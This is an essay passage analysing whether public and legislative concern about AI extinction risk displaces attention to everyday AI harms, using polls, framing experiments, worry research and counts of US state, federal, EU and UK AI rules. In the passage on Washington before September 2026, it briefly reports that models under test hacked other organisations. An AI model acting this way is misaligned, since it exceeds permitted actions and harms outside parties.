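The larger change happened before the September warnings. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of people expecting AI to do more harm than good in daily life rose from 44% to 55%, and the share expecting it to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% to 70%. Only 30% of employed people were concerned that AI might make their own jobs obsolete, up from 21%.

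*Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (ABC News, 21 October 2026) reports that 73% of Americans saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems. The figure was 65% for the loss of many jobs, 62% for people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI, 54% for greater economic inequality and 33% for human extinction. The poll did not specify how much damage the hacking would do, so the 73% figure doesn't show how many people fear a catastrophic attack.

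Worry about extinction has also become more partisan. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives had this worry in 2023. The share has since risen to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, at 44%. A limited capacity for worry can't easily explain why only liberals became more worried, so political loyalties or different news sources are more likely reasons.

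### How the question changes the order

The survey results are consistent, even though 73% were concerned about human survival and 33% saw a high risk of extinction. People can be concerned about an event they consider unlikely, especially if it would kill everyone.

YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports an even lower figure. In August 2025, YouGov asked 1,128 American citizens to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list. Of these, 55% chose nuclear war, 34% climate change, 26% a pandemic, and 16% robots or AI. The 16% excludes anyone who considered AI the fourth most likely cause. Someone who feared that terrorists would use AI to start a pandemic might well have picked "a pandemic" instead.

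Lists also remind people of problems they would not have mentioned themselves. In June 2025 Trippenbach's organisation, the Seismic Foundation, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries, including the United States and Britain. Without a prompt, people ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as an important problem. But when asked about particular effects of AI, 57% were concerned about its effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships.

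Chapman University's yearly survey of Americans compares fears about AI with other fears. Marketplace's *Americans increasingly fear AI, new survey finds* (2026) reports that the fear of AI harming the political process came third, after corrupt officials and another world war, and the fear of AI hurting the economy came seventh. Both ranked above cyberterrorism, one form that catastrophic misuse could take. Chapman published the results on 20 October but collected the data in the spring, so the survey isn't evidence of how Coxon's warning affected people.

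Pollsters can get different rankings even from the same people with the same opinions. Suppose that 100 people rate their worry about three AI risks from 0 to 10:

| | Scams | Job losses | Weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating given by each of 60 people | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| Rating given by each of the other 40 | 6 | 5 | 9 |
| Average rating | 7.2 | 6.2 | 5.4 |
| Share who rate it as their biggest worry | 60% | 0% | 40% |

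Weapons have the lowest average worry rating. If a pollster asks people for their single biggest worry, weapons come second and nobody names job losses, although everyone is at least moderately worried about them.

*What's scaring people about AI?*, by Travis M., reports how the website Clearer Thinking ranked 16 concerns by average rating. In October 2025, 403 people read about the concerns in random order and rated each from 0 (not at all concerned) to 4 (extremely concerned). Misinformation came first, followed by scams and the use of AI for authoritarian control. Superintelligence came 13th and low-quality AI content 14th.

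Everyday harms appeared near both the top and the bottom of the list. Only the top three items stood out clearly from most of the rest, and the order of superintelligence and low-quality content could be due to chance. The misinformation item was mainly about propaganda and deepfakes, so its first place isn't evidence that people worry much about faulty news summaries. The list had no item for biological or large cyber attacks, and the closest was autonomous weapons, which came sixth.

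On average, the participants were at least somewhat concerned about 15 of the 16 items, all except the possible suffering of AI systems. The rating scale let them give every danger a high score without choosing between them, so the results don't show that people can worry about many dangers at once. Participants' political views had no significant effect on their overall concern, unlike in YouGov's poll a year later.

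### Three experiments on distraction

A single poll can't show whether one worry reduces another. Hoes and Gilardi tested this more directly by randomly assigning people to read different headlines. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and balanced the samples for gender and political ideology. The first study, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part in more than one study.

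Participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiment read five headlines with short opening texts about AI's existential threats, immediate risks or benefits, while a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' texts would differ in topic but not in style.

In the first study, participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, various harms. Hoes and Gilardi then realised that this question might mix up the likelihood of a harm with its impact. In the second study, they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened, both rated from 1 to 10. The third study used all three questions.

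The table shows how the existential headlines changed people's ratings. The first two rows use the five-point scale, and the last two use the ten-point scale.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | +0.28 | Not asked | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | +0.18 | Not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
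| Impact of immediate harm | Not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, three or four would pass the usual significance threshold by chance even if the headlines had no effect. After they corrected for this, only three results in the table remained significant: both increases for existential harm and the first study's increase for immediate harm. The third study also measured capability on a ten-point scale, and neither increase on that scale was significant after the correction.

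The only sign of distraction is the fall of 0.42 in Study 2. Its corrected p-value was 0.051, and narrowly missing the usual threshold of 0.05 is not enough reason to dismiss it. But Study 3, which was larger, found a slight rise. The p-value for that rise implies a plausible range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which excludes a fall as large as 0.42 but allows one of up to about 0.2.

Even if the fall was real, it might not mean people cared less. After reading about extinction, a participant could think biased hiring software has less impact by comparison, without thinking it is any less common. In Study 2, people who had read the existential headlines rated immediate harms as more likely, though this was not significant after the correction.

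In the third study, people in every group rated immediate harms above existential ones for both capability and likelihood. They rated the two about equally for impact, which is surprising because existential harms could end humanity. This may be another case of insensitivity to scale, or people may give high ratings to anything that sounds serious.

These results are fairly strong evidence against the distraction hypothesis, at least in its simplest form. But participants saw five headlines once and answered immediately, while a news story can continue for weeks. Repeated stories might have a larger effect, or people might get used to them. Many participants had probably also heard warnings about extinction by 2024, so five more headlines may have added little.

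The same experiments could show whether headlines about immediate harms reduce concern about existential ones. Hoes and Gilardi report no figures for this reverse effect, but their data are public, so other researchers can calculate it. The result would cover concern about AI escaping human control, but not concern about biological attacks.

### The finite pool of worry

More generally, the psychologist Elke Weber's finite pool of worry hypothesis holds that people have limited emotional resources for worry, so when they become more worried about one threat, they worry less about others. The COVID-19 pandemic was a natural test of this because it suddenly gave people around the world the same new worry.

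Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, used the pandemic to test worry and attention separately. When attention to COVID-19 rose, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change did not. Sisco and colleagues conclude that there may be a finite pool of attention, but that evidence for a finite pool of worry is limited. Weber co-authored the paper, which makes the result more convincing because it went against her own hypothesis.

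In an early version of the research, Sisco (2020) reported that attention to terrorism fell too. That version made the stronger claim that worry spreads from one threat to another. People's sense that COVID-19 and climate change were similar explained only part of this effect.

Other studies of the pandemic found different results. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020. *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19* reports little evidence that their concern about climate change had fallen, and they considered it a bigger threat than COVID-19. Surveying the same people twice is a good way to detect changes in their views, but it can't separate the effect of the pandemic from everything else that happened in those 14 months.

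Marginal Revolution's *The finite pool of worry* (2022) quotes a Twitter study that supports the hypothesis. As COVID-19 cases and deaths rose, tweets about climate change became less negative and contained less fear and anger. But tone measures worry only indirectly. If the most anxious users had switched to tweeting about the virus, the remaining climate tweets would have sounded calmer even if nobody worried less about the climate.

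*Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people, calls the evidence mixed and mentions findings that worry about climate change falls during armed conflicts. This could be because people have a limited capacity for worry, but *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* describes another possibility, that people under immediate threat deliberately give slower dangers a lower priority. For example, a family sheltering from bombs can sensibly put off worrying about air pollution.

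The size of the supposed pool also matters. If total worry is fixed, any increase in one worry must equal the combined fall in all the others:

average fall in each other worry = increase in the new worry / number of other worries

In Hoes and Gilardi's first study, existential headlines raised the existential capability rating by 0.28. If the capability ratings measured worry, and people had a fixed amount of it divided only between existential and immediate AI harm, the rating for immediate harm should have fallen by 0.28. It rose by 0.18 instead. But if people also had nine other worries, such as money, health and war, and the fall were shared equally, each would have fallen by only about 0.03, too small a change for an experiment of this size to detect.

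The experiment is therefore evidence against a separate pool of worry for AI risks, but not against a much larger pool that includes everything in a person's life. In a pool that large, any one worry would shrink too little to matter.

The dispute over distraction could be continuing partly because attention and worry are different things. People who complained in September 2026 that everyone was talking about extinction may have been right about attention, even if the public remained just as worried about jobs and scams. People can stay worried about something through a month without news of it, but they are less likely to start worrying about a danger they have never heard of. A lack of attention may therefore matter more for AI-assisted biological attacks than for scams. None of these studies tested this, but it is a reason to think that attention may still matter even though worry is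 not finite.

### Which messages make people want to act

A person can be very worried about a danger and do nothing about it. Trippenbach and colleagues studied which messages about AI would make people want to sign a petition or contact their representative. They wanted to mobilise the public to demand stronger AI policy, and they regard extinction as a serious risk.

In a survey on 20 and 21 October 2025, 1,063 Americans compared 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each participant answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. This method, called maximum difference scaling, keeps people from calling everything important. Each message appeared about 3,500 times on average.

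Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, mostly among Trump voters and the oldest participants. Participants were more likely to pick messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling, and existential risk came last overall.

The result for weapons is the most relevant to catastrophic misuse, since most research on public opinion leaves that subject out or combines it with something else. Weapons scored better than existential risk, which suggests that people who reject talk of extinction may still respond to warnings about weapons. But three messages are a small sample of what could be said about a subject. For example, one unpopular message about AI as a therapist pulled down the average score for the mental health theme. Without it, the average would have been zero,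 meaning that people picked the other two messages as best and worst about equally often.

Trippenbach and colleagues also overstate how uniform the results were. They describe existential risk as the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", but it ranked second-worst for some groups and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. The best-performing theme was jobs. People in the focus groups cared deeply about the issue but rarely connected the threat to their own work with political action, and often thought retraining was their own responsibility.

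Trippenbach and colleagues explain the weak response to existential risk by arguing that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. These are plausible reasons for not acting, but people don't simply reject messages about existential risk. Hoes and Gilardi's participants rated AI as more capable of causing existential harm after reading only five headlines about it. The message test was almost a year before Coxon's warning, so existential messages might do better now.

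Like the polls Zhu used, a forced choice between messages can't show whether one worry reduces another. But Trippenbach and colleagues' strategy assumes the opposite of crowding out. They hope that concern about jobs and children will make AI a bigger political issue and create demand for rules that also reduce the most extreme risks. They did not test that last step. People who write to their representative about AI and jobs might get a retraining programme, which would not stop someone from making a pathogen.

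## Whether the two kinds of risk compete for lawmakers' attention

Whether fake reviews and biological attacks compete for government attention depends largely on the part of government. Congress can settle only a few questions at a time, so a representative may agree with a thousand letters about AI and jobs and still never vote on the subject. The committees and agencies around Congress can work on far more questions at once.

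### Working in parallel, deciding one at a time

*A Model of Choice for Public Policy* (Jones and Baumgartner, 2005) starts from the observation that politicians have more information than they have time to consider. Interest groups, think tanks and agencies supply it free, because a group that stays silent leaves its rivals to influence politicians unopposed.

Governments divide subjects among committees and agencies, so work on many subjects can move forward in parallel. But final decisions, such as votes of the whole chamber, are made on one subject at a time. Lewallen (2024), in *The influence of conflict on agenda setting in the US Congress*, calls the move from many issues to one the "serial shift". He adds that leaders who give an issue priority also give priority to the advocates and disputes that come with it.

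Jones and Baumgartner describe how an ideal official would use all this information. The official would combine the available signs of trouble into an index:

*L* = *w*₁*I*₁ + *w*₂*I*₂ + … + *wₖIₖ*

Each *I* is an indicator, such as the number of complaints about fake reviews, and each *w* is the weight the official gives it. The full model also includes a random error. If officials worked this way, with many indicators of similar weight, policy changes would follow a bell curve, with most moderate and very few extreme.

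Jones and Baumgartner examined yearly changes in the categories of the US federal budget from 1947 to 2003 and found far more tiny changes than a bell curve predicts, and also more enormous ones. They attribute this pattern to officials ignoring most indicators for years and then suddenly giving one a great deal of weight. There was plenty of information about problems at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq, for example, but policymakers treated it as irrelevant until photographs of the abuse came out.

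The same could happen with AI. Suppose an official scores the danger of AI-assisted biological attacks at 8 out of 10 but gives it a weight of only 0.05, which adds 0.4 to the index. If a frightening resignation raises the weight to 0.5, the danger adds 4, even though the danger itself hasn't changed. The formula doesn't determine whether the weight on fake reviews falls too. It must if the weights have to add up to one, but the official could instead become more worried about AI in general.

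It is normal for lawmakers to neglect an issue for years and then turn to it suddenly. Five years of neglect does not necessarily mean that another danger drew their attention away.

### Where the rivalry should appear

Everyday harms and catastrophic misuse can compete for government time, staff and money. Two AI bills may need the same week on the Senate floor, or the same adviser in a senator's office. Lewallen, Theriault and Jones (2021) blame part of the gridlock in Congress on committees' limited capacity to process information, though they accept that polarisation contributes. A technology ministry with a fixed budget can't spend the same money on a consumer helpline and a biology laboratory. Competition is most direct when a single bill covers both kinds of risk, because negotiators can then give up rules on one to secure rules on the other.

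Lawmakers' attention is limited, as a newsroom's is, and a subject loses the most to a competing one when few others share the same limit. If a chamber's leaders feel that two AI bills a year are enough, a third has to displace one of them.

Agencies with separate mandates are likely to compete much less. Officials at Britain's consumer regulator check whether a funeral company asked its staff to praise it, while specialists at the AI Security Institute test whether a model helps with pathogens. The two teams have different skills and legal duties, and neither could easily do the other's job. Both are funded by the Treasury, but they compete for that money only as each also competes with hospitals.

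When a committee holds several hearings on AI, competition for its attention is more likely to delay a subject than to shut it out. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines six hearings on AI oversight that one Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Three dealt with rules and legislation in general, one with the future of journalism, one with election deepfakes and one with the views of industry insiders. The senators spent one hearing on journalism rather than weapons, but they could take up another subject at the next.

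Lawmakers can also discuss several AI concerns in one meeting. At a House round table on "Artificial Intelligence and American Power", members raised military decisions made by AI, its energy use and its effects on the climate, according to an article on Rep. Dave Min's website. Elsewhere in Congress that day, their colleagues were debating surveillance powers, the war with Iran and the homeland security budget.

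### What federal documents mention

If everyday harms had driven catastrophic misuse off the policy agenda, official documents should rarely mention it. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) counts the risks in 684 federal documents on AI, including laws, bills and executive orders, from January 2020 to January 2026. It uses the same family of risk categories that Allaham's team used for the news, but gives totals for the subcategories, which separate scams from weapons.

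| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents that treat it in detail |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 160 | 62 |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 130 | 50 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 48 |
| False or misleading information | 91 | 25 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 10 |

About one document in six mentioned weapons and large attacks, and slightly more mentioned fraud. In the sample of news summaries that Allaham's team sorted by hand, violence and extremism of every kind made up about 1%. The two figures aren't comparable, because a long bill can list a dozen risks. Still, officials evidently had weapons and large attacks in mind while newspapers were writing about other things.

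The federal documents can also be compared with experts' concerns. When Saeri and colleagues asked their panel to pick three top concerns for the next five years, 26.8% included weapons and cyberattacks, more than chose any other risk. That category ranked only tenth of 24 by number of mentions in the documents, but 43% of those that mentioned it went into detail, the third-highest share.

Hung and colleagues used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sort the documents, after comparing several models with human experts on six of the documents. They counted bills that never passed the same as laws. Their archive leaves out general laws that apply to AI without being about it, so it would normally exclude a rule against fake reviews. It also cannot include secret documents on national security. The totals therefore miss some work on both kinds of risk, and nobody knows which kind they undercount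 more.

The gap is wider in the states. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) examines the reports of 18 state committees set up to study AI. Eight reports mentioned fraud and eight mentioned false information. About three mentioned cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm (the paper gives 16% in a table and 13% in the text), and none mentioned AI that pursues its own goals.

This may be a sensible division of labour rather than neglect. A state committee usually has to advise on schools, state agencies and local jobs, while defence against weapons is mainly a federal responsibility. The counts don't show whether a committee forgot about pathogens or left them to the federal government.

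### Counting state laws

The states have passed most American AI laws, though the total depends on what counts as an AI law. *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025* reports 1,208 bills and 144 laws for 2025, up from 634 bills and 99 laws in 2024. In *State Technology Policy Report 2025*, Brennen, Mohammed and colleagues count 159 laws.

Of the 144 state AI laws signed in 2025, 67 (47%) dealt with deepfakes. *Deepfake Legislation in 2025 Dominates State AI Bills Signed into Law* puts the number of deepfake bills at 301, so roughly 22% of them passed, compared with about 8% of all other AI bills. Lawmakers of both parties find it easy to vote for laws against fake sexual images, and many of these laws only extend an existing crime to cover deepfakes.

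*The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025) gives a different impression with a narrower count. It tracked 210 bills that could affect private companies and left out changes to criminal law, which excluded many deepfake bills. It classified 3.8% as chatbot bills, 5.4% as AI safety bills and 2.9% as bills on frontier or foundation models, the large general models that other products build on. Among these bills, then, the more extreme risks got at least as much attention as chatbots that year.

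In the first half of 2026, states passed more laws on companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, than on the safety of frontier models. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) reports that states had passed 109 AI laws by 1 July, down from 121 by the same date in 2025. Fourteen of the 109 regulated companion chatbots, whereas only two states had passed such laws in 2025. Illinois was the only state to pass a full safety law for frontier models, though Connecticut adopted protection for whistleblowers at the companies that make them.

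Chatbot laws are mostly about everyday harms, because each case is limited in size, even if it is terrible for one family. The rise of these laws alongside so few frontier laws would fit the idea that everyday harms are crowding out catastrophic risks. But the same pattern could also result from federal pressure, since in December 2025 the federal government threatened frontier laws and spared chatbot laws.

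### Three laws against dozens

The number of laws is a poor measure of how much they do. The table compares three groups of state laws.

| Subject | Laws | Main requirements | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes | 67 in 2025 | Mostly forbid making or sharing certain fakes | Vary by state |
| Companion chatbots | 2 in 2025, 14 in the first half of 2026 | Warn users that the chatbot is not human; deal with self-harm and with sexual content involving minors | Vary; Oregon lets individuals sue |
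| Frontier models | California and New York in 2025, Illinois in 2026 | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents; in Illinois, also pay for yearly outside audits from 2028 | Fines, up to $1 million for a first violation in New York |

California's SB 53 covers both catastrophic misuse and loss of control. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The causes it lists include expert-level help with a biological weapon and a model evading its developer's control.

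New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar to California's law but gives developers 72 hours, rather than 15 days, to report a critical safety incident. Illinois's SB 315 adds audits, which matter because outsiders can't easily check a company's own safety report.

A law against deepfakes mainly binds people in the state that passes it, so 50 states may need 50 laws. But once a company has published a safety framework for California, officials in Ohio can read it too. According to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill and described the process as a kind of reverse federalism, in which a few large states set a standard for the whole country. Three laws may therefore cover most of the relevant companies, and a fourth would add little unless it required something new.

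On the other hand, the frontier laws are fairly lenient. They mostly require companies to write plans, follow them and report failures, and a company can still release a model that worries people. Some chatbot laws are much harsher. Engine, which represents startups and dislikes such rules, reports that Tennessee made it a serious felony to knowingly train AI to simulate human conversation or provide emotional support in ways the law forbids, with damages of $150,000 for people who sue. Engine's account of how widely the law applies deserves some caution, but no frontier law exposes developers to prison in this way.

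Critics of everyday harms have less reason to feel overlooked at the federal level. A selective tracker by the law firm Steptoe (2026) listed only one enacted AI law by August 2026, the Take It Down Act of May 2025. Since May 2026, that law has required platforms to remove intimate images posted without consent, including deepfakes, within 48 hours of a request. Congress had therefore passed a law on an everyday harm but no general law on catastrophic misuse. One success among so many failures can't show that either subject blocked the other.

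### What happened after extinction entered the debate

The wave of warnings in spring 2023 was an earlier chance to test whether talk of extinction crowds out other work. Late that year, an AI governance analyst closer to the camp worried about existential risk compared evidence on policy, internet searches, social media followers and funding, and found little sign of distraction in any of it.

The main policy evidence that extinction risk did not monopolise officials' attention was President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023. It dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs, as well as dangerous models and synthetic DNA. An executive order is well suited to covering both kinds of risk because it can give agencies separate tasks to work on in parallel. Members of Congress also introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and election interference in the second half of 2023.

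At the British government's AI Safety Summit that November, by contrast, three of the four round tables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and one covered threats to democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers said that other international and national bodies were better placed to handle bias and misinformation, which is a reasonable defence if those bodies did handle them.

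The search data came from Google, starting in January 2022. A simple statistical model estimated how searches for existential risk affected searches for other subjects, after controlling for overall interest in AI. A rise of one standard deviation in searches for existential risk was associated with a fall of 0.3 standard deviations in searches for copyright and a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero.

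These estimates are reliable only if nothing else affected both kinds of search. A copyright lawsuit that happened to fall in a quiet month for extinction news would have made such news appear to draw searches away from everyday harms, even if it did not. Searches also measure public curiosity, which may have little to do with the hearings a committee chair schedules.

Funding is a better test, because grants come from limited budgets. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, or $114,000 a year. In August 2023, after the open letters, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. In November 2023, ten foundations announced they would spend more than $200 million on AI's present harms.

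Foundations take months to approve a grant, so they may have made some of these decisions before the warnings. The grants might also have been larger without the warnings. All of this evidence comes from the first few months and concerns talk of extinction. It makes a collapse in support for work on present harms very unlikely, but it can't show whether attention to scams and deepfakes has slowed work on biological attacks.

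### One European law

The EU AI Act is a good place to look for competition between the two kinds of risk, because it addresses both. People who publish deepfakes must generally disclose that AI made them, and companies must mark synthetic content so that software can recognise it. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. Breaching either set of duties can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

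The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, included a rule on labelling deepfakes but none for general-purpose models. Negotiators added rules for those models after ChatGPT appeared. In November 2023, shortly before the final talks, France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules on the underlying models. The dispute threatened the whole law, so Europeans could have lost the labelling rules because of an argument about powerful models. Both sets of rules survived. Negotiators weakened the model rules to get a deal and left the principle of labelling unchanged.

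After the law passed, the Commission's AI Office worked on codes of practice for both duties. It helped to produce the one for general-purpose models by July 2025 and began work on the one for labelling that November. The law set this order, since the duties for models applied from August 2025 and those for labelling a year later, though a small office may also have had to take the codes in turn.

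On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed changes to the AI Act as part of its "Digital Omnibus" (Loeb & Loeb, 2026). One change would have given existing AI systems more time to mark their output, while the timetable for the most capable models stayed the same. This would have delayed a protection against everyday harms but not those against catastrophic ones. However, the Commission said its aim was to make compliance easier, and it proposed much longer delays for AI used in hiring, credit and other sensitive decisions. Those delays are more consistent with pressure from business than with a sudden shift in concern toward catastrophic risks.

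### A British institute drops a subject

Britain is the clearest case of a narrowed agenda. When the government launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, it promised to examine everything from bias and misinformation to the loss of human control. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, and would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech.

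In this case, a single institute with one budget prioritized weapons and dropped bias. It still covered some everyday harms. The government's new list of priorities also included fraud and child sexual abuse, and a new team was to study criminal misuse with the Home Office. The distinction was now between crime and social harm rather than between small and large dangers, so the institute still covers scams that use AI but not biased hiring programs.

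This did not necessarily reduce Britain's total effort on bias, because the data protection and equality regulators kept their own powers over discriminatory software. Two months after the institute changed its name, a ban on fake reviews took effect, and the consumer regulator opened its first cases under the ban the following year. Nothing suggests that the institute's interest in pathogens hindered that work, and the theory of parallel attention would predict no such effect.

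### The bargain over state laws

American lawmakers have spent much of their time on whether the federal government should stop the states from regulating AI, a question that covers all the risks together. In 2025 Republican senators tried to add a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to a budget bill. The moratorium would have threatened rules on both chatbots and frontier models.

People with very different worries opposed the moratorium on state AI laws. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose main concerns were children and musicians, first negotiated a softer version with exemptions and then rejected it as inadequate. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Blackburn's objections were mainly about everyday harms, but they also helped protect states' freedom to pass laws against catastrophic risks.

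A second attempt, through the yearly defence bill, also failed. In December 2025 President Trump instead issued an executive order telling the attorney general to challenge state AI laws and telling agencies to consider withholding some federal money. Loeb & Loeb point out that an executive order can't strike down a state law, but it can discourage legislators from passing one.

The order listed child safety, but not frontier models, among the subjects that a federal law should leave to the states. Brennen thinks this may have influenced states' choices in 2026, when bills on child safety, data centres and consumer protection all advanced. If so, the frontier bills suffered because they carried more legal risk, and a legislator could have put a chatbot bill first without becoming any less worried about biological weapons.

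But Brennen and colleagues argue that the push for a moratorium seems to have spurred several Democratic states to pass strong AI laws, including New York's RAISE Act. The threat to override state law may thus have encouraged frontier rules in New York and discouraged them elsewhere.

Congress has shown that it can work on several AI subjects at once. Tech Policy Press reports that in the same month, Congress passed a defence bill with provisions on how the military and intelligence agencies use AI, and a House subcommittee advanced more than a dozen bills on online harm to children, some of them about chatbots.

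The risk of a trade has grown since then. In March 2026 the White House published what it wanted in a federal AI law, and Engine complains that this tied simpler questions to contentious ones about children's safety online. A senator negotiating such a package could accept weaker rules on frontier models in return for stronger ones on chatbots, or the reverse. That would be a clear case of one risk crowding out the other, and there might be evidence of it in the records of the negotiations.

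### Washington after 8 September 2026

Two days after Jacob Coxon's posts, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that his warnings had "jolted awake" some lawmakers. Gold's sources said that a safety bill by Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune was the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. The senators were working on the bill before his posts, so Coxon can't have prompted it, but his warnings may have made their colleagues more interested.

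Much else was under way before he resigned. In early August, Fortune (2026) described an executive order on advanced AI and security, a bipartisan proposal called the FRONTIER Act, and plans for a September summit on AI risk with China's president, Xi Jinping. On 10 August, the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026) released a letter asking the Speaker of the House for immediate hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies, because OpenAI and Anthropic had both announced that models under test had hacked other organisations.

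The September coverage can't have caused these steps, though earlier news may have contributed to them. The coverage could have changed the pace and the vocabulary. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown, and Common Dreams' *'Hit the Brakes'* (2026) reports that lawmakers responded by demanding liability laws and a ban on superintelligence. Nine days later, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), the Washington Post wrote that thought experiments about extinction were shaping the policy debate, and that some experts feared they would mislead decision-makers.

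The demands don't each correspond to one kind of risk. Depending on how Congress wrote it, a liability law could help both people defamed by a chatbot and victims of an attack. A ban on superintelligence would do nothing about fake reviews and little about a criminal who uses a weaker model to make a pathogen.

The White House accord of 29 September is the easiest result to credit to the coverage because it came three weeks after Coxon's posts of 8 September. Trump called the warnings a hoax on 14 September, but two weeks later he signed an agreement with AI companies. Public alarm is one plausible reason. But since at least early August, the administration had been planning a September summit on AI risk, the companies' own leaders were asking for rules, and an election was approaching. To separate these causes, historians would need drafts of the accord from before Coxon's posts.

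The accord is a set of voluntary commitments, so it needed no vote and took no floor time from a bill about deepfakes. It could still have reduced the pressure on Congress to pass binding laws on both everyday and catastrophic harms.

The midterm elections make it even harder to tell whether work on everyday harms slowed. Members of Congress spend much of October campaigning, so fewer hearings on scams that month would not show that their priorities had changed. Most state legislatures had finished for the year by July. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but voters had many reasons for their choice, and the new members do not take their seats until January.

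Agencies kept working on everyday harms. The FTC's settlement with Shein, which covered reviews among other things, came in November, and Britain's regulator still had five review cases open in October. But those cases began months before Coxon resigned, and agencies rarely drop a case because press attention has shifted. New investigations would be better evidence that everyday harms still have agencies' attention. A fair test would be to count new bills, hearings and investigations on everyday harms from September to December and compare them with the same months of 2022, the previous midterm year.

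Even that might be too early. Hung and colleagues found that several federal measures took more than a year to go from proposal to enactment, and one took 664 days. If a Senate aide put aside a draft on AI scams in September 2026 because of the extinction story, the law's absence might not be noticeable until the summer of 2028.
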